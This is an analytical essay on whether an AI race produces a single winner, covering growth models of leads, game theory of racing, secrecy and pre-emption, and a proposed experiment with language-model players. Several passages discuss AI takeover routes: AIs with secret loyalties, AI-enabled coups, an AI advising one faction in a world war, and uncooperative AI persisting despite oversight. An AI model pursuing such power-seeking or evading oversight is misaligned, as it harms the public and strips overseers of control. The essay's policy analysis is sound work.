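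The prize makes even a tiny lead very valuable. Suppose two companies race for nine rounds in the riskiest version of the game. If both always choose safety, each earns 59 points, 9 along the way and 50 from the prize. If one of them takes a single shortcut, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. It has a 10% chance of losing everything, so it can expect about 99 points, while its rival gets less than 9. But if both companies take every shortcut, they tie again with a 90% chance of losing everything, and each can expect only about 7 points.

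Almost every race of this kind has one winner because of how the rules award the prize. The game ends once the prize is won, so the winner's advantage lasts only until then. The experiment is better suited to showing when companies cut corners on safety, though the results depended on the model. Pham and colleagues tested seven models, and some with similar overall rates of unsafe development reacted quite differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five companies, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

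The researchers also tested whether the models understood the game, with 41 questions about its rules, the current state of a race and the likely payoffs. A model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its payoffs. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels they used for their answers, could alter their later choices even though the game was the same. If a model chooses the unsafe option only when it has a particular label, that choice is not evidence about races.

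### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varies the rules most likely to decide whether an AI race has a single winner. An experiment could do so by giving each of four rules two settings:

| Rule | One setting | The other setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victory condition | Only the team that finishes ahead wins | Each team's score depends on its own safety and prosperity |
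| Lead at the start | One month | Twelve months |
| Secrecy | Everyone sees research at once | Rivals learn of research a year later |
| Start date | Five years before RTAI is possible | Nine months before |

Combining the two settings of each of the four rules gives 16 versions of the game. One experiment could test all four rules, because every game counts toward the comparison for each rule. If researchers ran 12 games of each version, or 192 in total, they could compare 96 games that have one setting of a rule with 96 that have the other. Detecting a rise in single-winner outcomes from 30% to 50% requires 93 games per setting.

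The effect of one rule may also depend on another. Secrecy might matter little when the leader is one month ahead but a great deal when it is a year ahead, because a hidden lead has time to grow. To detect a 20-point difference in secrecy's effect between those two situations, researchers would need about four times as many games, or 48 of each version. They should then repeat all 768 games with several models from different companies. Running one model more often measures that model more precisely, including its biases, but cannot show how much those biases affect the result.

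The rest of the game would have to stay the same. A fixed written rule, not a facilitator, should decide whether a theft or an attack succeeds. Play should continue for some years of game time after the first team deploys RTAI. The final turn should be chosen at random and hidden from the players, because a known ending strongly affected the models in Chupilkin's games. Somebody who does not know which version the players had should classify each ending, and count a single winner only if its control lasts several turns.

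The researchers should exclude any model that cannot keep track of the game, repeat some versions with different wording, and have human teams play a few. If a rule shifts the play of humans and models in the same direction, the larger experiment with models becomes more believable, even if the humans are less aggressive overall.

Suppose one team ends up in control in 60% of games when only the leading team can win, but in 20% when each team's score depends on its own welfare, regardless of how long the lead is or whether research is secret. Much of the domination in existing games would then probably come from how their designers define winning. If the rate instead stays near 60% under both victory conditions but falls sharply when the lead is short or research is public, the structure of the race is the better explanation. Neither result would show which victory condition is closer to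 what real governments want.

The experiment would also need a rule for how much faster research becomes once AI does most of it, and the designers would have to take that number from outside the game. If the speedup is small, a twelve-month lead might never give anyone control, but if it is large, even a one-month lead could be decisive.

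## Growth models: when a small lead becomes decisive

A lead is a length of time, but its value in a conflict depends on how much more capable the leader's AI is at that moment. Capability here can be any quantity that measures what AI can do, such as the amount of research it completes in a month. How large a gap a given lead produces depends on how often capability doubles. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is a quarter of a doubling ahead, and its AI is 2^(3/12) = 1.19 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the leader is three doublings ahead, and its AI is 2^3 = 8 times as capable.

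These ratios stay the same as long as the growth rate does. A leader that is 1.19 times ahead today will still be 1.19 times ahead in ten years, because both developers grow by the same percentage. Reinvested money behaves in much the same way. Katja Grace (2014) asked in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, why anyone should expect an intelligence explosion when money grows only at a steady exponential rate. One possible answer is that an AI twice as capable might improve itself at twice the rate, whereas doubling the size of a fund doesn't double its rate of return.

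### Adding research feedback

In Bostrom's account, the speed of AI progress depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises his view that the effort rises faster after a "crossover", when the AI does much of the work of improving itself. Bostrom also thinks further improvement will probably get easier. Grace adds that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. On this view, a project can pull away from everyone else only after its AI has taken over most of the research.

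In a simple model of research feedback, capability grows at a rate proportional to its square. When capability doubles, the AI adds new capability four times as fast, so its percentage growth rate doubles. In suitable units, capability at time *t* is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date when the formula reaches infinity. Capability doubles between twelve and six months before *T*. The next doubling takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks.

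A rival three months behind follows the same curve but reaches infinity three months later, so its capability is 1/(*T* + 3 − *t*), with time in months. The leader's advantage, which is its capability divided by the rival's, is 1 + 3/(*T* − *t*).

| Time before *T* | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 1.08 |
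| 3 months | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 month | 4 | 2 |
| 1 week | 14 | 5.3 |

A year before *T*, the race looks close. The leader then becomes 14 times as capable as its rival, even though its lead in time does not grow. Rivals who judge the danger by the current capability gap would therefore see little reason to act until the last few months.

### Diminishing returns, compute limits and slow experiments

Squaring capability is a strong assumption, because it implies that research gets no harder as it advances. If an AI twice as capable does twice as much research, but each further percentage of improvement also takes twice as much research, the two effects cancel out. Capability then grows at a constant percentage rate, and the ratio between the leader and its rival stays the same. If the research needed instead increases by a factor of 2.8 with each doubling of capability, capability grows only with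 the square of the time since the project began, and the ratio shrinks. A rival that started three months late would trail by a factor of 1.78 after one year and only 1.11 after five. Research feedback therefore increases a relative lead only if it is stronger than the growing difficulty of the research, and how strong it is in practice has to be measured.

Even very strong feedback can't take a real process to infinity. The formula fits infinitely many doublings in before *T*, so each doubling would eventually take less time than a chip needs for one calculation. At any moment, a developer has a fixed number of chips and a fixed supply of electricity, and better software can get only so much out of them. Beyond that limit, growth depends on building chip factories and power stations.

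Such a limit gives the rival time to catch up. Suppose both developers have to stop at the level of capability that the leader reaches one month before *T*. The leader has a fourfold advantage when it gets there. The advantage falls to threefold after one month and twofold after two, and the rival catches up after three months, which is the length of the leader's original lead. If the leader also owned twice as much compute, its limit might be twice as high, but that lasting advantage would come from its chips and not from having started first.

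Slow experiments limit the growth rate. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that AI research can't go from below human level to far above it in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects take longer than that. The size of the limit depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If 10% of a research project's time goes on training runs or laboratory tests that nobody can shorten, instant thinking makes the project at most ten times faster. A one-year doubling time could then fall to 1.2 months, and a three-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 5.7. If the fixed part is 50%, the doubling time can't fall below six months, and the same lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of at most 1.4.

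AI progress can be quick even without a sudden jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. If the share of jobs rose evenly over those three years, a three-month lead would be worth about seven percentage points. A company whose AI could do 60% of jobs while its rival's could do 53% would probably make a lot of money, but it could hardly dominate the world. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff (a slow rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term. The risk of a single winner would be greater in the last year of Davidson's model, when AI might improve much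 more in three months.

### When rivals speed up together

So far, each developer has sped up only when its own AI reached a given level. A public breakthrough would speed up both developers at once, which would make a surprisingly large difference.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to dominate everyone else at 30% or more. He thought a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world during the industrial era could have conquered it, so at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. He disagreed with people who told him that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get that far ahead. He argued that the leading project only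 has to hoard more discoveries than its closest rival, because it can use everything the others publish as well as its own secret discoveries.

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time in this argument. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the distance between them barely grows, and the gap in seconds nearly disappears. Published work is the equivalent of that wind in AI research. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house.

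When capability doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead is 1.19 times as capable as its rival. Suppose the pace then rises to one doubling a month. If each developer accelerates only as its own AI improves, the lead stays at three months and the ratio climbs to 8. If a published discovery accelerates both on the same day, the ratio stays at 1.19, and the rival needs only about a week to reach the leader's level on that day.

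Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff driven by shared progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought a company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start. A reader asked whether the lead in ideas, which does not shrink, might decide a conflict, and he accepted that it might. Even then, shared progress makes a single winner less likely, because a constant lead in ideas becomes a shrinking share of what both sides know.

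### How rivals catch up

Theft directly shortens the lead. If the rival copies the leader's model and ends up one month behind instead of three, the leader's advantage one month before *T* falls from fourfold to twofold. With strong feedback, the leader still pulls away again, but it reaches a fourfold advantage ten days before *T*, about three weeks later than it would have without the theft. A compute limit could prevent it from ever reaching that point. If growth stops a month before *T*, the leader's advantage never exceeds twofold.

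Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. That comparison probably understates what theft could do in an AI race, because the Soviet scientists still needed plutonium after they had the plans, while a developer that already has the chips can run a stolen model the same day it gets the weights.

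Much of the catching up comes from published research rather than theft. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with the code. Companies allowed this partly out of self-interest, because the most talented young researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish. Leading developers have since become more secretive about their best models, which makes long leads easier to keep.

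Publication also limits how long a lead can get. If the leader publishes everything after two months and rivals need one more month to implement it, no rival with enough compute and skill falls more than three months behind, however strong the research feedback is. Implementation time matters because, as Bostrom notes, copying an idea takes effort, and its originator can have an effective monopoly for a while even after explaining it to everyone.

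Staff and interns who change jobs also spread ideas. They can't legally take the model weights, but they know which approaches worked and which wasted a year. Rivals need their own researchers to use this knowledge, and Bostrom mentions that some firms do original research partly to stay able to absorb other people's. A runner-up that gives up research to save money may therefore lose the ability to imitate the leader quickly.

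Bostrom thinks openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. But it could also narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives, so that nobody can use a safety method that takes extra time and still win. Games of Intelligence Rising often ended in close finishes of this kind.

### Capability is not control

An AI 14 times as capable as the next best gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage only if the owner can use it to dominate the world. Bostrom introduced the term. His argument that a fast takeoff would produce such an advantage begins with the gap in time between rival projects. Countries have typically developed nuclear weapons and long-range rockets years apart, so if the takeoff lasts days or weeks, one project could finish before the next begins. For a time, its AI would be the world's only superintelligence, with no comparable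 system to oppose its plans.

Others take the conversion to military power almost for granted. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* asserts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* lists possible superweapons, including advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic-pulse weapons and decisive cyberweapons. It also describes a slower route, in which AI does most of the work in the economy and the country that can run the most AI becomes the richest. That wealth would give the country great influence over others even without full dominance.

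These claims are hard to assess until someone specifies the steps. For each route, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes asking which actors could use it, what materials it needs, how long they would need to control the AI, and how others could counter it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A rogue employee might control a superintelligence for a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup for a few days, so neither could use a route that takes months of manufacturing.

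Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, takes his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. Small but technologically advanced countries also repeatedly conquered large empires. His comparison may be roughly right about the value of a 30-year lead, but the steamships had already been built by 1860. A country 30 years ahead has had time to build its weapons, train people to use them and pay for both, while an AI project three months ahead may have only the designs.

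### Factories and nuclear weapons

The lead formula also applies to production, and the slowest necessary step determines how much of the leader's advantage survives. The leader's AI might design a far better drone three months before the rival's AI arrives at the same design. If drone production doubles once a year on both sides, the leader will have 1.19 times as many drones, even if its AI was 14 times as capable when it finished the design.

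There are two good replies to this. AI might speed up the factories too, by running robots that build more robots, although somebody must first build enough robots with existing machines. Or the leader could choose a route that needs no factories, such as a cyberattack that disables the rival's data centres. The second reply seems stronger for a short lead, because a successful attack would stop the rival from catching up and give the leader years to build everything else.

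A leader also has to avoid nuclear retaliation. If a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and the leader can disable each with 99% reliability, three survive on average. The chance that none survives is only 5% if the failures are independent (0.99^300). For a 90% chance of no retaliation, the leader would need 99.965% reliability against each weapon, and nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand. But the failures may not be independent, because a single attack on the command system could disable nearly every weapon at once, or fail and leave them all usable.

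A superior AI might try to get around nuclear arsenals instead, by making a rival economically dependent or persuading its leaders to give way. Nuclear threats deter invasion much better than they deter growth or persuasion. But a rival that sees itself becoming permanently dependent might threaten to use its weapons before that happens, so the leader would still have to convince it that submitting was safer.

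Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not conquer the world. One reader in Grace's group thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third suggested that a country would refuse a 50-50 gamble between world domination and destruction, but an AI without human caution might accept it. Grace observed that even if the plan had worked, it would have depended on a large country and been hard for any small group to carry out.

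### Taking a state from within

A company that gains control of a government does not need to defeat its army. Kokotajlo thinks small groups often take over large organisations, and he imagines a company using AI to improve its lobbying and activism until it controls the US government. He usually assumes that the company's own AIs will have taken over the company first.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more detailed case in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse to help, and AI that does their jobs would remove that check. The report identifies three dangers: AI workers could be loyal only to the head of a government or company, AI systems could have secret loyalties that their users can't detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. For a coup, the front-runner's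 advantage over foreign rivals matters less than its advantage over the courts, police and armed forces of its own country, which may be much slower than an AI company to adopt the technology.

*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* (2026) applies this reasoning to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that helps users carry out cyberattacks faster and with less expertise. The post argues that some kinds of coup become more plausible when a coordinated attack needs fewer people, because a small group could cause disruption at the right moment without overwhelming force. Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access to Mythos so they could strengthen their defences. This spreads the defensive benefits beyond a single firm, but everyone outside the group still lacks that access.

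Christiano has been more sceptical about companies than about states. He told Kokotajlo that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress speeds up. In Grace's reading group, he argued that even a company that had become 1,000 times as productive might still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a government would be more likely to confiscate its assets than to lose a fight with it. A coup would prevent confiscation by removing the people who could order it, but the new rulers would control only one country. To control the world, they would still need the kind of national lead Christiano described, because other nuclear powers would remain.

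An AI could also gain power through conflicts between humans, as the AI advisers did in the China-led game. The reading group discussed how a few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztec and Inca empires. Several readers objected that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The AI's success would then depend on whether that faction could do without its advice after winning.

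### Pooling resources and copying strategies

Runners-up can combine, but the longer they wait, the more of them it takes to match the leader. In the feedback model, a rival three months behind has 80% of the leader's capability a year before *T*, so two such rivals that pooled everything would have 1.6 times as much as the leader. Matching the leader would take four such rivals a month before *T* and 14 a week before. An alliance that forms only once the leader is obviously dangerous may therefore form too late.

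Adding capabilities in this way overstates the alliance's strength, since two teams that know the same things don't know twice as much together. Kokotajlo also expects coalitions for sharing AI research to be harder to form than trade embargoes, because he thinks AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. Chips are easier to pool than people, so an alliance has better prospects the more progress depends on compute. Kokotajlo adds that a successful alliance is just another project, which could itself become the single winner.

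Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption gives a more general reason to expect a balance of power. The name comes from board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such games, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano uses the assumption to argue that aligned AIs can compete for control as hard as rogue ones, since they can copy whatever a rogue AI does to gain influence. In an AI race, this would mean that a developer with 10% of the world's resources can keep roughly 10% of the influence by copying whatever works for the others.

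EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* (2026) uses the assumption in a model of human oversight, not of rival developers. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one, and gives both the same ability to reproduce. The uncooperative pool still settles at about 25% in the central estimate, because cooperative AI accidentally produces some uncooperative successors and developers find and correct only part of the problem. Equal strategies therefore do not lead to fixed shares if one side keeps losing members to the other.

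The two sides' growth rates don't have to be exactly equal to delay a takeover. If one side's AI doubles in capability every ten months and the other's every twelve, a faster side that starts with 10% of the total capability needs almost 16 years to catch up. If both double twelve times as fast, it needs only about 16 months.

Research feedback is a more serious problem for imitation. A rival that copies the leader's every decision three months later can still fall from 80% to 7% of the leader's capability, because it can't copy the head start. Imitation preserves shares only if each side grows in proportion to what it already has. Some strategies are also unavailable to anyone who cares about the consequences. For example, the aligned AI in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario would not copy its rivals' threats of mass death. And a rival can't copy an attack that has destroyed its own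 data centres.

### How long a takeover takes

Speed alone can produce one winner in a game only if gaining control is assumed to take less time than the lead lasts. Faster research increases the ratio between the leader and the runner-up, but as Kokotajlo's two cars show, it does not give the leader more time. If AI research becomes twelve times faster but factories, armies and parliaments do not, a leader with a three-month lead still has only three months to build weapons or win over generals. If everything becomes twelve times faster, the leader can do in three months what would have taken three years at the old pace. Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution relies on something close to the second case.

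Designers often set how long a takeover takes without stating it. Under the full-turn rule in Intelligence Rising, dominating the world through cyber power takes one or two years, while in the AI 2027 exercise the facilitator decides the timing. If the leader is three months ahead and the facilitator rules that a takeover takes one month, the leader wins before anyone can match its AI. If the facilitator rules that it takes twelve months, the runner-up has an equally capable AI for the last nine.

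## Game theory of racing, secrecy and pre-emptive attack

A developer that sees itself falling behind can cut corners on safety, offer a deal or attack. Growth formulas leave out these choices because they put each developer on a fixed path. Game theory studies such choices, where each side's best option depends on what the others do. Its basic idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own.

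### How much safety a leader can afford

Several later models of AI races build on the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

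A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

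*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With half the enmity (*e* = 0.5), it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

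All teams in the model feel the same enmity, but the *e* in this derivation is the runner-up's. The leader's own feelings about losing do not affect the limit, so a leader that wants to be careful should try to convince the runner-up that losing would be bearable.

The model's rules give the whole race to the highest score, so it cannot show whether an AI race tends to produce a single winner. It can still show how much danger people will accept if they believe that the winner takes everything.

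### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. They thought the first was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting. For two teams, their formulas give these results:

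| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | Disaster risk, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Disaster risk, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | µ/(2*e*) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | Own capability/(1 + *e*) | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Lead/*e* | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every column. The last two rows are harder to compare. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the two teams need only be close. Two strong teams that are nearly level would both be fairly careful if neither could see the other's capability, but both cut corners if they can. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so openness becomes more dangerous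 relative to private knowledge. At low enmity and low µ, openness is the safer of the two, as the last column shows.

Adding more teams usually raises the chance of disaster. At *e* = 1 and µ = 1, five teams that know everyone's capability face an 83% chance of disaster. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to beat four others.

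In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add luck, and a number *m* sets how decisive a small advantage is. A team that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting its safety wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. In their main example, public information is safer than private information below roughly *m* = 6 and more dangerous above it.

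When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals stay careful. Public information then mostly makes the race safer, because a team that learns it is far behind stops taking desperate risks. When luck hardly matters, public information makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a technology matures, and they use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb, and they put far more money into speed. This fits the theory, but the world war also gave them good reason to hurry.

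If AI follows the same pattern, openness about progress would reduce risk early in the race and increase it near the end. This is a problem for a treaty, because governments are most likely to want one near the end, and they can't verify it without information about each other's progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both invest less in it. Most games of Intelligence Rising ended with several teams deploying RTAI and each making its own safety roll, so the losers' safety mattered there too.

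### Companies, states, and states acting through companies

A company that loses a race to a domestic competitor loses profits, but its owners keep their legal rights and may own shares in the winner. If that makes *e* about 0.25, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can keep safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its independence has an *e* close to 1, so with the same lead the chance of disaster is about 80%.

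However, companies have less reason to fear the disaster itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster as costing a company only its own future profits. They note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A government is responsible for many more of the people at risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies in particular to care more about avoiding disaster, but in their model a democracy still cuts back on its own safety when it races an autocracy that takes bigger risks.

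Unlike states, companies also have a government above them that can impose the same rule on all of them and fine the ones that cheat. States can attack their rivals with missiles.

In most games of Intelligence Rising, states raced through companies, which mixes the two sets of incentives. In a hypothetical case, the leading American company has a domestic rival 0.1 behind, with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival 0.2 behind, with an enmity of 1. Against the domestic rival alone, the leader could choose safety of up to 0.4, but the Chinese rival, though twice as far behind, limits it to 0.2. An American safety law would not help the leader, because the Chinese rival would still hold its safety to 0.2. A treaty with China would raise the limit to 0.4, and going higher would also require the American law.

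In this kind of race, a government that signs a treaty also has to rely on companies to comply with it. Those companies run the data centres and may know much more about their own models than the government does. A foreign government has an even harder task, since it must judge whether a company is training a commercial product or a weapon.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither races than if both do. The models in Chupilkin's experiment faced this kind of payoff. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

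The game two governments are playing depends on what they believe. Suppose that dominating the world is worth 1 to each government, and that defeat and disaster are worth 0. If both hold back, they keep their independence and get the benefits of AI more slowly, which is worth 0.8. A government that races alone can be careful and has a 10% chance of disaster. If both race, the chance of disaster is 60%, and each is equally likely to win if disaster is avoided.

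| A government's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | 0.8 | 0 |
| It races | 0.9 | 0.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing gives each government a higher payoff whatever the other does. If both governments think even a careful solo project has a 40% chance of disaster, racing against a rival that holds back is worth only 0.6, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The game changes when their estimate of that risk reaches 20%, so greater pessimism about the technology is enough to change it, even without goodwill on either side.

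A government that puts the value of mutual restraint at 0.5, perhaps because it expects its rival to cheat or to gain ground in some other way, would still race at a 40% risk. Restraint also depends on both governments thinking the risk is high. If one of them thinks the solo risk is 10%, it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival will race because it knows this.

A stag hunt can still end in a race. If racing alone carries a 40% risk of disaster and racing together carries a 60% risk, a government does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If the risk of racing together were 80%, that threshold would fall to one in three, so an agreement needs less trust when the race looks more dangerous.

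*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four key assumptions behind the case for racing, including the belief that somebody else is racing or soon will be. In a stag hunt, this belief can be self-fulfilling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing.

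*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes why the risk of even an enormous catastrophe may not stop competitors from deploying dangerous AI. Suppose a company is certain that its rival will deploy a system with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and it could deploy an equally risky system first. The catastrophe is just as likely either way, so however bad it would be, only the reward for being first affects the decision. Fear restrains a competitor only if holding back would lower its own risk. It would if the rival stopped too, or if two deployments were more dangerous than one. It would also if the harm fell on the reckless developer alone, as in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), but a runaway AI would harm others too.

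The two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, so they can respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible only when the better of the two companies' AIs gets ahead of that research. At low levels of risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. At medium levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

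Their formulas give the lowest risk of disaster at which the two companies would jointly prefer to slow down. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both advance at full speed, and that safety advances at 60% of that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety then lowers profit growth by 4 percentage points a year, so the companies jointly prefer to slow down if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 4% a year. Each company alone may still be tempted to race at that level of risk.

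When the companies show restraint, the leader pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the follower continues at full speed. The leader gives up its lead, so the race tends towards a tie. But the model would be unlikely to produce a single winner even without restraint, because both companies keep earning profits until there is a disaster.

### What secrecy does

Hiding a lead can protect the leader, because nobody attacks or joins forces against a project they don't know about. South Africa concealed its nuclear weapons programme, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that no rival responded by starting a race.

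But rivals who can't check their suspicions may assume the worst. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet Union wanted Americans to believe they were too far behind to compete, and the US Air Force did believe the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans might have held back if the Soviets had been able to prove a real lead. Proof of how few missiles the Soviets had might also have calmed the Americans.

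Secrecy also undermines agreements, because a side that stops wants to know that the other has stopped too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that advance until they decide to stop for good. Every advance raises a company's profits but also risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits forever. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the growth in profits no longer makes up for the risk, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see it and do the same.

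If the news travels slowly, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps creating danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain to happen eventually. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar result for companies that develop models internally before releasing them. The longer a company can keep a new capability to itself, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding that both will go slowly.

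Better monitoring doesn't always help. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the companies can both stop on an agreed date when it takes more than about 2.3 years on average to find out that a rival has stopped. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first is worthwhile only if detection takes less than seven months. Fudenberg and Koh chose these figures as an illustration, and they include a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing, which is far higher than most people would assume. The harmful range between seven months and 2.3 years also disappears once each company gives the other a 12% chance of being willing to stop. Still, inspectors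 who can catch a cheat only after a year or so may do less good than their governments expect.

A secret lead also delays any coalition against the leader. Suppose three governments must all be convinced before they act, and each has a 50% chance per quarter of discovering the lead on its own. On average, it would take more than nine months for all three to find out. If the first to find out could convince the others immediately, it would take only about three and a half months. But that government would have to share its evidence, which might expose its spies. If the leader has strong research feedback, matching it takes more rivals as time passes, so the six-month difference could decide whether a coalition is still possible.

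### Why a runner-up may attack first

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so some peaceful deal should usually be better for both. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states fight anyway. If one side is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep treating the other well afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to technology, arguing that when a new development could shift the balance of power, rivals may attack to prevent it.

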